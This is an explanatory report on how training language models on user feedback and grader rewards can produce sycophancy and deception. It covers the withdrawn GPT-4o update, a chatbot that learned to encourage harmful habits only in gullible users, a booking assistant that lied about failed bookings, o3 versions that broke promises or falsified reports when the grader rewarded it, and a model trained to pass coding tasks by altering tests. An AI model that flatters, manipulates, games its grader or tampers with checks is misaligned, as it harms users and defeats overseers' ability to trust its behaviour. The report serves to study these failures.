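Across 97 of the two-week shopping runs, models with a larger share of failures among their lessons usually scored lower at the end. The rank correlation was −0.81, where −1 would mean a perfectly reversed order, and it was still −0.61 when the runs judged by the true outcome were excluded. Kongsilp acknowledges that the relationship is partly circular. A model that has already collapsed can produce only failures as lessons, so low skill also causes bad lessons.

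The first night gives better evidence, because all the models started at about the same level. Of the 20 models that learned through some version of the reader with the usual nightly schedule, seven took in a failed attempt on the first night, and six of those ended between 0 and 3. Of the other thirteen, twelve ended at 28 or higher, and the one that ended lower never received a lesson.

All the users were simulated, and most conditions had only three to five runs. Kongsilp designed the WebShop shoppers and built the stricter reader after seeing the polite give-ups. The reader's labelling guide included an example almost identical to the reply about the loafers, so its success with similar shoppers isn't an independent test. The shopping models also got a second try after a rejected attempt under every judge except the true outcome, which may have affected the comparison. The results show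 how politeness can ruin a learner, but not how often this would happen with real users.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it pleased users too much. The update, fully released on April 25, flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback, which had made the replies "overly supportive but disingenuous".

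OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller explanation. ChatGPT's training combines several reward signals, and the update had added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

A small change in weights can make training favour flattery over honesty. Suppose the main signal scores an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings make up 20% of the total, the honest reply scores higher, at 0.74 to 0.66. At 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, at 0.72 to 0.68, even though the main signal's scores haven't changed. OpenAI doesn't give its actual weights.

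OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, but none of those the company used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, though they hadn't been asked to look for sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the users' response and launched the update.

That user trial wasn't an independent check because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that had helped cause the problem. A model that has learned to win approval should do well in a test that counts approval. The testers' unease was more useful because they were asking whether the model behaved as intended.

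OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday, April 27. The next day it began restoring the earlier version of the model, a process that took about 24 hours. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and long-term satisfaction, and let some volunteers try models before release. It also promised to block launches over behaviour problems even when user trials looked good. It kept user ratings, which it still described as often useful.

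The incident doesn't isolate their effect, because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI thought that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone might have combined to cause the problem. But other evidence from real users supports the same conclusion. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined conversations that could disempower people, for example by weakening their control over their own beliefs or decisions. Users gave these conversations a larger share of thumbs-ups than average.

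Meta also limited its use of thumbs-ups when it trained chat characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. It used predicted thumbs-ups to help select training examples, but not as a direct reward. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that signals from users stayed noisy even after extensive filtering, whereas the team could control the quality of annotators' preferences more closely.

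Their main reward came from a model fitted to the preferences of trained annotators, and it could also mislead. For version 12 of the characters, the model scored the new replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time on prompts from users, but only 43.7% of the time on internal prompts. When real users tried version 12, the depth of their engagement fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning that training has gone too far. Engagement is also an imperfect goal, since people can spend a long time in conversations that do them no good.

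### Learning whom to mislead

GPT-4o's flattery was widespread enough for OpenAI to notice it within days. A model that flattered only the people who rewarded it would be harder to catch. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed how training on ordinary feedback can produce such a model.

They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, and repeatedly trained it with KTO, the method that needs only a verdict on each reply. Other language models played the users. After each round, the sixteenth of conversations with the highest ratings counted as thumbs-ups and the sixteenth with the lowest as thumbs-downs. There were four settings:

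- Users of a therapy chatbot wanted support for a harmful habit.
- Customers wanted a booking, but the booking tool always failed, and they couldn't see the error.
- People asked whether to try something risky, such as gambling.
- People with strong political views asked for the chatbot's opinion.

At first, all the users rewarded bad behaviour. Within a few rounds, the therapy chatbot encouraged drug use and theft, and the booking assistant claimed that failed bookings had gone through.

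The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by having only some users reward the chatbot for encouraging harmful habits. The chatbot could read notes that described these users as gullible or dependent on it, and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else sensible advice.

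The early rule learners would have done the same. The notes separated users who said "good" to encouragement from those who said "bad", so the learners would have used discrimination to add the condition "if the user is gullible" to the rule, although nobody had asked for it.

Treating susceptible users differently can raise the average score even if few users are susceptible. Suppose encouragement scores +1 from susceptible users and −1 from others, while good advice scores −0.5 and +0.5. If 2% of users are susceptible, encouraging everyone averages −0.96 and advising everyone averages 0.48. Encouraging only the susceptible users and advising the rest averages 0.51. The gain over advising everyone is only 0.03, but there is no feedback to counteract it.

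The feature needn't be related to gullibility. In another test, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, which was red for susceptible users and blue for the rest. The chatbot learned to use this difference faster than the descriptions of character, perhaps because the word "gullible" had made it more careful. When the opening messages were identical and the chatbot had to work out during the conversation whether the user was susceptible, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with others. Half of the users in these tests were susceptible.

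Williams and colleagues tried two main remedies. They mixed standard safety examples into every round, but this did little to stop the harmful advice, even when safety examples made up 75% of the training data. They also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. That often reduced the problem, but no version of the filter was best in every setting. In therapy and politics, the chatbot still became harmful by learning from borderline conversations that the filter let through.

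Filtering also changed how the booking assistant deceived customers. The assistant stopped lying about failed bookings and began to talk them out of booking, for instance by raising doubts about the weather in New York. The filter missed many of these replies, even though it had explicit instructions that hiding an error from the user was deceptive. Composer similarly avoided bad verdicts without doing the work, by asking unnecessary questions.

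Public tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change after the harmful training, and none when only 2% of therapy users were susceptible. The safety examples improved some scores without making the therapy chatbot safer. A general test is unlikely to include the condition that triggers the behaviour, so Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting replies to the kinds of users that appeared in training. MONA wouldn't have helped, because the therapy chatbot's harmful advice was contained in a single reply.

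All the users were simulated, and some of the settings were artificial. A booking tool that always fails is unusual, and the users who took up a risky habit had a good experience with it, which the researchers call unrealistic. The experiments therefore don't show how common such behaviour would be, but they show that a small minority of users can be enough to teach it. The harmful behaviour also appeared in larger models, with up to 27 billion weights.

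### Siding with the grader

The therapy chatbot behaved differently depending on who judged it. A more capable model could learn a broader rule of working out what its grader rewards and doing that. During training, this is hard to distinguish from doing what the developers want, because a good grader rewards the same behaviour.

To separate the two, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI gave models false beliefs about what different parties wanted (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026). They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. One copy learned that the grader preferred one way of writing code and that users preferred the opposite, while the other learned the reverse. If both copies wrote code the way the grader supposedly preferred, the model was following the grader's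 preference over the users'.

Stating the preferences in a prompt would have been easier but less reliable, because models sometimes recognize such prompts as tests. In one example, a model decided to side with users because it expected graders to reward that.

The team examined four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. The grader was an automatic program, not a person. Across 14 coding tests, later versions followed the grader more strongly when it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leaders or the law. Their behavior changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, so they hadn't simply become more responsive to everything in the documents. The increase was clear in some tests and uncertain in others.

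In a further test, about honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then couldn't finish its coding task without it. One set of documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leaders who wanted honesty. In the other set, the grader rewarded honesty and the leaders wanted the task finished.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise: grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise: grader rewards honesty |
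|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Researchers often compare such gaps in *log-odds*, the logarithm of the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Højmark and colleagues used this scale for coding style because a difference in percentages can't grow much near 0 or 100. On this scale, the gap in promise-breaking grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. The pattern was similar in a test where the model could falsify a regulatory report.

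The late version's good behaviour is as worrying as its bad behaviour. It kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, so an operator who saw only those cases would have had good reason to approve. But the model seems to have learned to keep promises on the condition that the grader rewards honesty. More disapproval of broken promises might only teach such a model to recognise more precisely when graders check for them.

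Training that rewards cheating strengthens a model's tendency to follow the grader's preference. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained the open model gpt-oss-120b on coding tasks that it could pass by altering the tests. When choosing between two ways of writing lists, the original model shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, and the retrained one by 86. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points.

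Højmark and colleagues tested the method on models they had trained to please a known party. It usually identified the right party, but was less successful with the model trained to please users. They also had to revise the invented documents many times before the method worked, so a small shift in another model might only mean that the documents had failed. Most importantly, the trend over time comes from a single training run of one model family, so it shows that reinforcement learning can make a model favour its grader, but not that it always does.

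### What users notice and models miss

Users also catch mistakes that models overlook. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, measured how much users' complaints help. They took good answers to 500 hard questions and had a language model plant an error in each, in four different ways. For example, the model shortened a database command so that it deleted every user account instead of only the inactive ones. Other models then tried to improve the faulty answers, with or without a simulated user's comment.

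A large model fixed 86.3% of the planted errors without a comment and 95.6% with a comment explaining how to fix the error. A small model improved from 42.7% to 77.9%. A smaller test also included less informative comments.

| What the comment revealed | Large model: errors fixed | Small model: errors fixed |
|---|---|---|
| No comment | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Only that the answer was wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
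| What the problem was | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

Even a bare "this is wrong" helped, although it contains no more detail than pressing "bad". It signals that there is an error, which the model can then find and fix using its own knowledge.

Real complaints from recorded conversations seemed to help as well. The large model dealt with the user's problem in 89% of cases when given the complaint and 70% without it. For the small model, the figures were 53% and 26%. These results are less certain because a language model judged whether each new answer had addressed the complaint, which favors answers written in response to it. Its judgments also agreed poorly with a human annotator's (a kappa of 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), though they agreed well on the planted errors (0.81).

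Earlier research had found user feedback too noisy to improve answers much. Don-Yehiya and colleagues think faulty evaluation partly explains this. They selected cases where only the answer written with feedback had solved the problem, and asked a strong language model to judge which answer was better. When the large model had written the answers, the judge chose the corrected one in only 54.6% of cases with planted errors and 34% of cases with real complaints. It often preferred an answer that had better style but still contained the error.

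The judge was weakest on errors that a similar model had been unable to fix without help. Models may therefore have trouble recognizing fixes for the same mistakes they have trouble fixing, which would explain why a second model's opinion can't always replace a user's complaint. Filters like the one that missed the booking assistant's excuses may be limited in the same way.

The researchers only had models revise answers and did no training on the feedback. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) takes that further step. Suppose a user asks for YES or NO, the model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains that the answer should have been one word. The method shows the model the complaint and recalculates the probability of each token in the original answer. For each token, the learning signal is

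log(probability with the complaint) − log(probability without it).

If the probability of the comma after "YES" drops from 0.6 to 0.03, the comma's signal is about −3, while the probability of "YES" may hardly change. The penalty therefore falls on the part of the answer that caused the complaint, much as it does with Cursor's written hints, but nobody has to write a hint.

This evidence supports relying on complaints more than on praise. Don-Yehiya and colleagues left out positive feedback because they were studying how to repair answers, and OpenAI considers a thumbs-down a fairly good sign that something went wrong. People thank an assistant for many reasons, but they have less reason to complain about good work. However, users can only complain about problems they can see, and the customer whose flights were never cancelled did not yet know that anything was wrong.

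Kongsilp suggests learning from what users do later, such as returning a product or cancelling a booking. Politeness doesn't affect these actions, and they can reveal a failure that the user couldn't see at first. But they come days or weeks after the decision that caused them, so the learner would have to search much further back for that decision than it does after a button press.
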